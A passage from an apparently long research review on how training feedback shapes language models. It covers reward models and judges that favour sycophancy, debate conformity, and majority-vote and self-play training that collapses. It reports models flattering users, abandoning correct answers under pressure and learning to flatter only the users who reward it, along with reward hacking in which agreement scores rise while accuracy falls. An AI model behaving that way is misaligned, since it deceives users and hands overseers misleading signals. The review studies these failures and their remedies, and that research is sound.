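change in agreeing share = p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m is the average of exp(reward/β) for each kind of response, and Z is the same average over all responses. Agreement grows whenever m_agree is larger than m_correct. The change is small if the student already corrects the user nearly every time. For example, with the same rewards, a student that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing 7% of the time.

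The exponential gives great weight to the highest-scoring responses, so average rewards can be misleading. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0.5 and the tenth earns 3. Agreeing responses then average 0.75, less than corrections, even though the highest-scoring responses are agreeing ones.

| Penalty strength β | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
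| Before training | 50% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 1/4 | 99.7% |

With a strong penalty, the student agrees slightly less than before. As the penalty weakens, the few agreeing responses with very high scores increasingly determine how the student responds.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. They had a model write 64 responses to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions.

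The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers agreed more often on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others. The same reward model can therefore encourage sycophancy on some questions and honesty on others.

### Judges who prefer agreement

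Human raters favour agreement, but not strongly or consistently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in three public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%.

How much raters reward agreement seems to depend on who they are and what instructions they get. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, the preferred response to invalid claims about morals or relationships was 23.4 percentage points more likely to be the agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries to study diverse values, the difference was 2.3 points in the other direction. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more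 when they wrote the prompt themselves, partly because they may share the mistake in it. The comparison fits this idea, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

An AI judge's instructions can introduce the same preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on these criteria and another on criteria that favoured the opposite.

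After 1,000 steps, students trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for students trained on the opposite criteria and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups had grown from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0. This effect is small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps favoured agreement and others did not.

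### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model overly agreeable. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI explained that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. OpenAI said in a follow-up post that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

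The added signal came from users rather than another model, but the case shows that a reward for pleasing people can change a widely used product. ChatGPT's users were also rating answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the preference for agreement to be strongest in that situation.

### Agreement learned from examples

Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy without testing earlier training stages. Yang and colleagues tested three models whose developers had released a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage. Higher scores in the table mean more sycophancy.

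| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping right answers (SycEval) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoing opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
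| Protecting self-image (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the model already scored at least 92% as high after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the preference-trained model did. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. Scores for protecting the user's self-image were 27 to 35 points higher after SFT than in the base models.

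The 92% figure understates the effect of the later stages on the opinion test, where 50% is neutral. Counting only points above 50%, Tülu 3's score after SFT was 83% of its score after preference training. OLMo 3's opinion score also rose by 11.7 points in its last stage, reinforcement learning with grounded rewards, so rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't stop a model from echoing opinions.

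Yang and colleagues say that frontier models wrote "a sizable portion" of the SFT data, but they do not give the share. Those models had gone through preference training, which may have made them agreeable, and the students may have learned this by copying their answers. The experiment can't rule out this indirect effect of preference training. Retraining a student without the model-written answers would be a better test.

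Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a "sycophancy direction" inside the models. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT. But the top one for OLMo 3 contained math word problems, including one about a farmer called Mr. Johnson. The measure may pick up named people and a friendly tone as well as sycophancy, so the comparison of checkpoints is stronger evidence.

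### Why studies disagree about the cause

Part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the researchers point out that such a count mixes two things: how much a suggestion influences a model, and how strongly the model favoured its original answer. They measure both with log-probabilities:

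lead = log( P(model's own answer) / P(suggested answer) )

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong answer 20%, a lead of 1.1. A push of 2 changes its answer. After further training, the same model gives the two answers 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6, so even a push of 3 doesn't change its answer. The trained model looks less sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced it more.

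Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints from five families of models, using multiple-choice questions. When the suggestion came with the question, every base model already gave more weight to some sources than to others. A professor's claim had more influence than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this order, with 196 of 200 comparisons between suggestions going the same way in the base model and its finished version. Much of the suggestions' influence came from mentioning an answer, without anybody endorsing it.

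When the user objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models largely kept their answers. Every later checkpoint gave up right answers more often than its base model did, even when their answers had equal leads. When the user named another answer, the later checkpoints switched to it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came with the question. OLMo 2 gave up even the answers with the largest leads every time.

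Yang and colleagues' base models had the highest SycEval scores, which seems to contradict this. But every SycEval challenge proposes a specific wrong answer, and half of them come before the question, so the score includes a lot of the deference that Yao and colleagues also found in base models. Llama 3.1 8B, the only base model that both groups tested in conversation, gave similar results. It switched about half the time when Yao and colleagues named another answer, and its SycEval score was 59%.

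The findings on rewards are also compatible with those on SFT. Pretraining and SFT determine the initial share of a student's responses that agree, and the formula for agreement starts from that share. Preference training can then raise or lower it, depending on the judge. Both groups found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give up right answers and OLMo models more likely to, although they tested different versions of OLMo.

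The groups disagree about which training stage matters most. Shapira and colleagues regard preference training as a major cause, and Camila Blank and colleagues (2026) found that models' tendency to give way when challenged grows mainly at that stage. Yang and colleagues consider preference training secondary. They traced only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and developers of the largest models rarely release intermediate checkpoints.

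### Teachers who give way

A tutor that agrees with a student's mistake fails when the student most needs correcting. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested tutors for this using scripted students who held misconceptions in six school subjects. Some students defended their mistakes with advanced jargon, such as terms from relativity in a lesson on basic mechanics. Others said their notes supported their answer, or asked the tutor not to tell them they were wrong.

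GPT-5.2 gave in more often to appeals to notes or feelings than to jargon, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave in to jargon. Kasneci and Kasneci also report how often two judges disagreed, because it can be hard to tell whether a tactful reply corrects a mistake or gives in to it.

A student can sway a teacher model just by mentioning an answer. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 switched to an answer suggested by a simulated student on 6% of questions. The accuracy of the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano rose or fell by as much as 15%, depending on whether the student mentioned the right answer. A teacher that comments on a student's attempt always has the student's answer in its prompt. If the teacher endorses "17 × 6 = 112" and a developer then fine-tunes the student on the conversation, the mistake becomes part of the training data.

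Simulated users create a similar problem when they supply the reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes training on ratings from simulated users, some of whom reward validation or short-term satisfaction. The researchers consider such feedback realistic for at least a minority of people. Even a small minority could matter, because a student can learn to flatter the users who reward flattery while treating everyone else normally.

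The models playing the users may also be too easy to please. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) warns that models trained to be friendly assistants may be unrealistically agreeable when they imitate people. Such a simulated user could approve of a poor answer that a real person would question.

### Models that yield to each other

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Developers hope the models will catch one another's mistakes, but a model with the right answer may abandon it.

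Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3 70B and mixtures of the two. When the models disagreed at first and at least one was right, pairs without a judge failed to agree on the right answer 55–86% of the time. This figure includes debates that ended with the models still disagreeing, so it overstates how often the model with the right answer gave in.

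With a judge, the wrong side won 31–59% of the time across groups of two and three. For pairs, the range was 36–46%, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

Debate still helped in some settings. Two Qwen models and one Llama model debating without a judge scored 73.0% on a difficult knowledge test, compared with 66.5% for the better model alone. When the researchers instructed debaters to be more or less agreeable, results were worst when all of them were highly agreeable and best when the group included both agreeable and independent debaters. Some willingness to change is useful because a debater that never changes its answer can't learn from the others.

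In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of one small model were shown reasoning from other copies and adopted the group's most common answer at rates of up to 85.5%. Conformity was high even when each copy saw only two others. In the worst setting, seeing the others' reasoning led the copies to abandon 70% of their previously correct answers. The groups often voted for a wrong answer even when at least one copy had given the right one.

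Copies that revised their answers alone were at least as accurate as copies that debated, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Revising alone is therefore a good remedy for such groups, though Bertalanič and Fortuna tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not assign them roles.

A model that switches to a wrong answer may be sycophantic, or it may have found a wrong argument convincing. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried to counter any preference for agreement by telling debaters that they would be rewarded for correctness. This did not reduce the number of switches from right to wrong answers. The instruction may have been too weak, or the debaters may have been honestly mistaken.

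### Reducing sycophancy

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

penalty = β · log( m_agree / m_correct )

This gives 0.5 in the first example, which exactly cancels the extra reward for agreement. In the example with a few very high-scoring responses, it gives 0.25 when β is 1, even though agreeing responses get a lower reward on average.

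They did not test this penalty in training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a related penalty on feedback about poems. When they used a reward that included the penalty to select the best of several responses, the feedback depended less on whether the user had said they liked the poem.

Both methods rely on detecting sycophancy accurately, and a student might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty from Shapira and colleagues also requires knowing which of the user's claims are false.

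Developers can also intervene after training. Yang and colleagues shifted the models' activations away from the sycophancy direction and had a judge rate the sycophancy of their answers to 20 leading questions on a scale of 0 to 100. The average score fell from 23 to 17 for SmolLM3, from 27 to 16 for OLMo 3 and from 22 to 16 for Tülu 3, with little loss of coherence. With so few questions, only the drop for OLMo 3 is clearly larger than chance variation.

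Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. A tutor that stores information about its students could leave it out of the prompt when marking their work, which requires no access to the model's weights.

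How a disagreement is presented also affects whether a model gives in. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) showed models their own answer to a question and a conflicting answer from another model. The models were more likely to accept the other answer when it came as a user's reply than when they compared the two side by side. A casual "The answer should be C" was more persuasive than a formal critique. When a student disputes a mark, a developer could therefore have the teacher compare both answers in a fresh prompt, without the conversation that led to the dispute.

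## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some developers reward a model for agreeing with itself, usually because they have questions but no answer key. The model answers each question many times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. This needs no teacher, judge or human labels, and at first it often works almost as well as training on true answers. If training continues long enough, accuracy usually falls, sometimes until the model gives the same answer to every question.

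### Voting without an answer key

*TTRL* (2025), by Yuxin Zuo and colleagues, introduced the best-known version of the method, which self-play systems also use to mark answers to problems that a model has invented:

1. The model writes several responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
3. Responses with that answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
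4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model votes on the next batch of questions.

If p is the share of responses that give the most common answer, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

new share = p · exp(1/β) / ( p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p )

Suppose 55% of the responses to a question give the same answer and β is 0.5. Each round multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(1/β), or about 7.4, so its share rises to 90% after one round and 98.5% after two. The arithmetic is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Real updates move only part of this distance in each round.

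This predicts a limited improvement over a whole set of questions. Suppose the most common answer to each question has a 55% share of the responses and is right on 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, the remaining 45% of responses are right. A single response is then right 52% of the time before training and 69% after two rounds. Its accuracy can never exceed 70%, the accuracy of the original vote.

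In practice, models can do better or much worse than this. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that Zuo and colleagues' training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 66.4% to 85.2% when a vote among 64 responses decided each answer. After training, even single responses were right more often than the vote had been before. Other models lost the ability to answer questions they had usually got right. Both results are possible only because training on one question also changes the answers to other questions.

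### Rewards for confidence

Some methods reward confidence instead of agreement, on the assumption that a model is usually more confident when it is right. Several measure confidence by entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 split has one of 0.06.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, by Bingxiang He and colleagues, compares four confidence rewards with majority voting. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The table shows how training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each reward went wrong.

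| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Accuracy declines gradually |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Accuracy declines gradually |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy | Responses become repetitive |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Responses become repetitive |
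| Probability | High probability for the response as a whole | Responses become too short |

These failures follow from how the rewards are calculated. If a model gives every token a probability of 99%, a 100-token response has a total probability of 37% and a 200-token response has 13%, so the shorter one gets a higher reward. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards padding. If a 100-token response has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 400 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each lowers the average to 0.11.

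### A rise followed by a fall

The researchers trained the model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and tested it on three competitions. Majority voting at first matched or beat training on true answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem, and nearly every setting eventually failed. With the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

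The timing of the collapse depends heavily on the starting model. In the same kind of training, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, got rewards that were more than 80% accurate throughout the run. The researchers call eventual collapse inevitable, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

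*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting worked only for models with extra training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Self-certainty failed in every setting tested, although it was among the slowest to decline in the Qwen3 comparison.

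Llama 3.2 3B did benefit from majority voting when the researchers first fine-tuned it on worked reasoning that led to correct answers. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not help. Voting can therefore build on outside information the model learned earlier, but does not replace it.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues reported that after the collapse, their model wrote essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Because the final answers agreed almost perfectly, the responses earned close to the maximum reward.

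### When wrong votes cancel out

Bingxiang He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was correct. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

They then trained the model separately on six problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. The model became more confident in its mistakes, but its answers to two problems outside the training changed from wrong to right. Both had also improved when the model trained on them directly, and its most confident responses to them were usually right from the start. The training probably made the model more decisive in general, which helps on problems where its most confident responses are already usually right.

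A larger test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all of them, but the model's scores on two competitions had improved.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains how this can happen. Each training step adds up the changes from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to one set of weights. In batches of at least 64 problems, each problem contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to it. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of 256 problems. The researchers calculated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

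Wrong votes largely cancel if they push the weights in unrelated directions. A hundred equal pushes then add up to about ten times a single push, compared with a hundred times if they all point the same way.

The researchers tested this by comparing the updates from different rewards with the update from true answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A value of 1 means the two updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they point in broadly opposite directions. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

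| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Agreement with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers with errors that favour short responses | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers with more errors of that kind | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.90 |

Random errors did not change the direction of the update, but the same number of errors that shared a pattern nearly ruined the update. Majority votes also agreed with true answers for the four other models tested, including two Llama models.

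Despite the agreement at each step, the two kinds of training had different results. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on DeepScaleR, another set of maths problems. Training on majority votes raised the accuracy of single responses on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, and training on true answers raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a 64-response vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% after training on majority votes, but to 84.5% after training on true answers. Training on votes therefore mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more reliably.

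Some of the improvement went beyond giving the original majority answers more often. Among the hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After training, 13 of these had a right one, about three times as many as expected by chance.

Twenty steps were too few to produce a collapse. However, the errors from successive steps were partly related, and they added up slightly faster than random errors would. The small component they share could become a serious problem in a longer run.

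### A habit that every problem rewards

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes how a small shared error could grow into a collapse. The theory is meant to explain why the number of training problems matters. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable when Bingxiang He and colleagues trained it for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but it collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding's mathematical model contains N yes/no questions. Each question has its own adjustable setting, and one shared setting shifts all the answers towards yes or no. In a language model, the shared setting might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Training on any question changes the shared setting, but a question's own setting changes only when that question comes up. With 1,000 questions, the shared setting therefore gets 1,000 times as much training as each question's own setting.

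If half the questions lean towards yes and half towards no, their effects on the shared setting cancel. But this balance is unstable. With three responses per question, the average push towards the preferred answer is

push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of that answer. If p is 62% for every question, both sides push with a strength of 0.057. Suppose chance then moves the shared setting slightly towards yes, so that p becomes 65% for the questions that lean towards yes and 59% for those that lean towards no. The pushes become 0.068 and 0.044, and the difference moves the shared setting further towards yes.

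The effect reverses once p passes about 79%, because few responses then remain to be changed and the push gets weaker as p increases. Collapse is therefore a race. Each question has to become confident in its own answer before the shared habit takes over, and adding questions slows this down. In Ding's simulations, the habit tends to win when

λ² · N · G > 2.6

Here λ is the strength of the shared setting, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. With λ at 0.1 and p starting at 62%, G is about 0.51 and the threshold is about 500 questions, compared with 536 in the simulations. Above the threshold, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, no better than guessing. It means little that the threshold is close to the 512 problems in the Qwen3 experiment, because Ding chose the value of λ, and halving it would more than quadruple the threshold.

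Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training on true answers, it trained on its own majority votes. It often collapsed into giving the same answer to every question, and did so more often when it had more training problems. A version designed so that no single setting could push all answers the same way never collapsed, but it did once such a shared setting was added back. This is strong evidence that the shared setting caused the collapse in this network.

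The theory predicted individual cases less well. Its predictions were correct 71% of the time, no better than always predicting a collapse. Rewarding the network for an even mix of yes and no answers stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance, and its answers settled into another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

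Both explanations attribute the damage to shared errors, but they imply different choices of data. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* recommends fresh and varied problems, and predicts trouble when a model revisits the same ones until their errors accumulate. Yet Qwen3-1.7B-Base went through its set of 32 problems 600 times without collapsing. On current evidence, a small set is the safer choice for training on votes, especially when the developer mainly wants better answers to those questions.

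### Preventing collapse

Stopping early can preserve the initial gains, but no fixed number of steps works for every model. Bingxiang He and colleagues trained seven models with settings chosen to speed up collapse, and the models failed at points ranging from step 14 to step 195. Shafayat and colleagues saw the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jump when accuracy collapsed. A developer can detect these signs without an answer key, but by then the model is already past its best. A small test set with known answers gives a better indication of when to stop.

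*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also proposes choosing between starting models by how long each trains before collapsing, because models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training on true answers. The researchers say this requires no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, and checking that requires an answer key.

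Filtering out wrong majority answers would work if the filter were accurate enough. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the answer key to exclude problems whose majority answer was wrong, and training remained stable. Without a key, developers have to rely on signs of uncertainty. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalises overconfident responses and questions with little agreement.

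Such filters are weakest against confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 55% of the time and the filter requires 12 of 16 responses to agree. The mistake passes about 9% of the time. If training on other problems makes the model more confident, so that it gives that answer 90% of the time, the mistake passes 98% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that neither agreement nor entropy could identify the hard science questions on which voting would help small models.

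Another option is to compare a model's answers across different wordings of the same question. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), this kept the vote's accuracy stable for three Qwen models, while the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply. The comparison can catch mistakes that depend on the wording, but not mistakes that the model repeats however the question is worded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to correct popular wrong answers, which adds evidence that the model's own responses cannot provide.

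Developers can also mix in some true answers. Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on DAPO-17k with true answers for 20% of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
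| True answers for a chosen 20%, votes only where they seem reliable | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Providing true answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because wrong votes on the rest still caused a collapse. Training on that fifth alone, without any votes, worked better. The successful method used two small classifiers. One estimated which votes were reliable. The other was used to find problems where a true answer would change the update most, typically because the vote was wrong but some other responses were right. Training skipped problems that neither classifier selected.

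*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on 1,000 problems with true answers gave an average accuracy of 39.4%, compared with 38.3% for the best method that used 45,000 problems without true answers. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with a confidence reward raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. The gain was 3.2 points when the researchers kept only unlabelled problems on which agreement grew during training in the same way as accuracy did on the labelled ones. *GeoMin* (2026) argues that this kind of selection also discards useful problems, so better filters may raise accuracy further without more true answers.

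## Self-play: one model sets the tasks and another solves them

Majority voting removes the need for an answer key, but someone still has to supply the questions. In self-play, the model generates its own opponents or tasks, so the practice material can grow as the model improves.

Self-play comes from board games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and the rules of Go and played millions of games against itself. It then won all 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The rules determine who has won each game, so the program needed no human judge. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, which kept the games difficult but winnable.

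Most uses of language have no such rules, and a model that is good at one kind of task may be poor at others. Self-play for language models therefore needs a substitute for the rules.

### Playing against an earlier version

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses human text as the substitute. The model answers prompts from a fine-tuning dataset, and training then makes the human answers more probable relative to the model's own. The updated model writes new answers for the next round. For each prompt, training tries to increase

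margin = λ · [ log( new(human answer) / old(human answer) ) − log( new(own answer) / old(own answer) ) ]

where "old" is the version that wrote the answers and λ sets the scale. This is the DPO method with the human answer always preferred. In effect, the new version learns to tell human text from its predecessor's text. The game ends when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, because nothing then separates them. SPIN can get more out of a set of human answers, but it has no way to surpass them.

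SPIRAL, by Bo Liu and colleagues (2025), trains a model on games that have a winner. The model plays tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against itself in text, and a program awards the points. This training appears to help with other tasks. In a comparison in *R-Diverse*, by Li, He and colleagues (2026), SPIRAL raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths tests from 42.6% to 47.0%.

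### The proposer and the solver

Most recent systems give the two sides different jobs. A proposer makes up tasks and a solver attempts them. In a typical version for computer code, one round goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program on the input and records the output.
3. A data gate, which is a filter, admits the task to the training pool or rejects it.
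4. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output several times.
5. The solver earns a reward for each correct prediction, and the proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded. Reinforcement learning updates both.

Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), uses one model, under different prompts, to set the tasks and solve them. R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), trains two separate copies of a model, one to set maths questions and the other to solve them. It has no program to check the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

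The systems also differ in how they reward the proposer. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, then according to *CompassPlay* (2026), the reward in Absolute Zero is

proposer's reward = 1 − s, if s is above 0 and below 1

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it gets right in six earns 0.25. Tasks that the solver always or never gets right do not qualify. R-Zero uses the share v of the solver's responses that give the most common answer:

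proposer's reward = min(v, 1 − v) − penalty for repetition

R-Zero's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree. But this reward doesn't distinguish hard questions from badly worded ones, since both can split the solver's answers.

Both rewards exclude tasks at the extremes because such tasks teach the solver nothing. GRPO reinforces the better of several attempts at the same task, so if every attempt gets the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce. For a solver that succeeds with probability p and makes G attempts, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the chance of this as

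chance of no signal = pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If the solver gets a task right half the time, the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is below 1%. The chance is 43% if it gets the task right 10% or 90% of the time, and 92% if it does so 1% or 99% of the time.

### Seven runs with and without a gate

When self-play fails, developers usually try to fix the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the data gate, which controls which tasks enter the training pool, matters more. The researchers used Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles, training it to write programs and predict their output. The gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if it finished with the same output both times. With the gate off, every task in a readable format entered the pool.

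They also tested grounded and intrinsic versions of both the solver's and the proposer's rewards. To earn the grounded reward, the solver had to match the program's real output. For the intrinsic reward, it wrote 16 answers, and each earned the share of the 16 that agreed with it. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, measured against the real output in the grounded version and against the output the proposer had claimed in the intrinsic version.

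The table shows the solver's accuracy after training. Before training, it was about 14% on the coding task and 53% on the "twin" task, a simplified version of it.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Coding task | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 63% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
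| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

On the coding task, every run with the gate improved greatly and the rest collapsed. The most striking result is in the third row, where the solver reached 67% even though neither reward used the real output. Apart from 32 starting tasks, the only outside information in that run was whether each program ran and gave a consistent result.

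To follow the collapse, Pu and colleagues measured

gap = average reward for agreement − share of answers that are correct

If all 16 answers are the same wrong number, the reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the gap between them is 1. In both ungated runs with an intrinsic solver, the gap rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps because the solver had learned to give matching answers regardless of the program. With the gate on, the gap stayed small, presumably because the solver's most common answer is a useful guide to the correct one when a program has one definite output.

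A grounded reward failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output varies from run to run. For example, a program that prints an unordered set of words may list them in a different order each time. The recorded output is then only one of several possible outputs, so the solver's reward depends partly on luck.

The twin task removes this ambiguity because each valid program has exactly one result. Its programs are expressions such as ADD(x, MUL(y, 2)), built from 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Without the gate, grounded solvers no longer collapsed on this task, but intrinsic solvers still got worse. Ambiguous programs therefore explain why the grounded solvers failed, but intrinsic solvers can fail without them. The test had only 150 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 4 points, so the falls of 15 and 35 points are clear but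 the gains of 7 to 10 points with the gate on are less certain.

Pu and colleagues also describe a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". On the coding task without a gate, an intrinsic solver collapsed sooner when its proposer had a grounded reward. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, and that the solver's answers to these converge faster, whether or not the answers are right. This explanation fits poorly with their other suggestion that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. On the twin task, however, the solver with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 38% compared with 18%. The paradox may therefore not hold in general, but a grounded proposer clearly didn't protect a solver whose own reward depended only on agreement.

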